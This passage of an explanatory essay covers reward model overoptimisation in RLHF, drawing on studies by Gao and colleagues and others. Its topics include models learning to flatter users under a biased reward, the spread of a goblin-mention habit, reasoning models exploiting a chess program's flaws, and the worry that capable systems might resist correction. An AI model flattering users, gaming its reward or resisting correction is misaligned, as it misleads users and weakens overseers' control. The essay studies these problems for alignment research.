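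Suppose one answer in 1,000 flatters the user, and the reward model wrongly scores flattering answers five points above the others. After training, flattery makes up 13% of answers at h = 1 and 96% at h = 2. The strength h determines how strongly the answers respond to the scoring, as the stakes did for taxpayers, but the developer sets h directly and needs no field experiment to learn how the answers respond.

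The developer can also stop training. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original system, which discourages gaming by an amount they choose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and gave no better score at a given distance from the original system. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Unlike a tax authority, which can't return taxpayers to their earlier behavior, a developer who saves copies of the system during training can go back to the best one. In the medical example, that would be the copy from about step 240.

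Collecting new data is easier too, since a developer can generate as many answers as it likes without releasing anything. It can then ask people to compare the shifted answers and refit the reward model. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

b × d × log k.

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), another simulation with a gold model, also found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and that improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

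New labels correct the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but not mistakes that the raters themselves make. If users enjoy flattery, they will give flattering answers a thumbs-up again next month.

The developer also cannot always keep a shift contained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. As mentions rose with the personality switched on, they rose by nearly the same proportion with it off. Answers containing the words also turned up in the training data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the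 cause. This habit was mostly harmless, but a more serious one could spread in the same way, and restoring an old copy of the system would not remove it from the training data.

Some problems from the earlier sections disappear. Nobody is wronged when a reward model underrates a good answer, and nobody bears a burden to get a high score. Only the people who later use the system can be harmed.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

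Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers that people or a trusted model already ranked. Those pairs typically predate training, but the harmful mistakes are the ones the reward model makes on answers that become common during training.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy they had designed to predict the improvement better.

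Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some mistakes affect training more than others. If the reward model wrongly ranks two answers that both score below the system's current average, training generally moves away from both. Overrating a very rare answer also has little effect at first, but the guarantee Shang and colleagues prove for this case weakens exponentially as training continues. This fits the flattery example.

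Some scoring errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a more common but mediocre answer was worth 0.8, and all others were worth −1. With correct scores, training got stuck for a long time on the mediocre answer. When the mediocre answer was wrongly scored at −1, training went straight to the best one.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter system.

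| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | 20–40% | 37–62% |
| System trained with it | Kept improving | Became much worse |

Preferring a comforting answer because it uses bullet points would be a correct choice made for an unsound reason. Training on such choices may produce more bullet points instead of more comfort. Two reward models are enough to show that accuracy can fail to reflect a large difference, but not to show what caused it. Reward models that Lai and colleagues trained to give sound reasons also produced better systems, which gives the explanation some support.

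The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Reward models that reason before scoring did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train systems.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model's held-out accuracy does predict training results. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong correlation between the two in simulated robot tasks, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark predicts training results significantly better than others do. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of data. Accuracy may be a better guide when reward models differ mainly in overall quality than when several good ones come from different sources. A developer choosing between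 good ones should run a short training trial with each and have people compare the resulting answers.

### Does proxy error limit safe optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Training never achieves its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and no formal objective fully captures what the developer wants. Whether these gaps make strong optimisation harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution. The paper says nobody can know that tail, because nobody can write down the true goal. Developers therefore can't tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, so they should stop early or restrict the model's capacity.

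The premise that some error always remains is sound. But the argument also treats harm as a plausible default, relying on results like those El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved for particular distributions. The tails of a distribution aren't the only thing that matters, since Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi show in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model can also diverge from its goal because it ignores the causal links between goal, proxy and features. The experiments give reason to expect harm when a developer optimises for a long time against one fixed reward model, but they don't show that harm is a general rule.

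People can rate a sample of answers without a formula for quality, so they may be able to measure the error even when nobody can write down the goal. The point at which further optimization starts to reduce quality is also partly predictable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%.

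The square-root form fitted Aouad and colleagues' results barely better than a plain logarithm, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. The researchers did not test human ratings or train a system on the scores. Their formula shows how the limit grows with more data, but a developer would still need some trusted ratings to find the limit for a new system.

A developer who checks quality regularly may not need to know the limit in advance, because they can go back to an earlier copy of the system once quality falls. This works badly for rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 rated answers has a 74% chance of containing none. It also fails when the raters like the flaw, as users did with the flattering model.

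*Take Goodhart Seriously* also assumes a fixed objective and says that feedback between a system and its surroundings would only strengthen its conclusion. The goblins support that view, but new labels weaken the conclusion, because each new reward model allows some further optimisation. The evidence is therefore stronger for a limit on optimising against any one reward model than for a fixed cap on a system's total training.

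The case for a cap is strongest if a system could become impossible to correct before anyone noticed the decline, because it would then be too late to go back to an earlier copy. This outcome is the main worry in the paper, but it depends on the separate premise that capable systems tend to resist correction whatever their goal, which the overoptimisation experiments don't test. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites newer reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess program when they could not win by legal play. A developer of such systems has less reason to trust a curve fitted to earlier ones, which strengthens the case for stopping well before the predicted peak.
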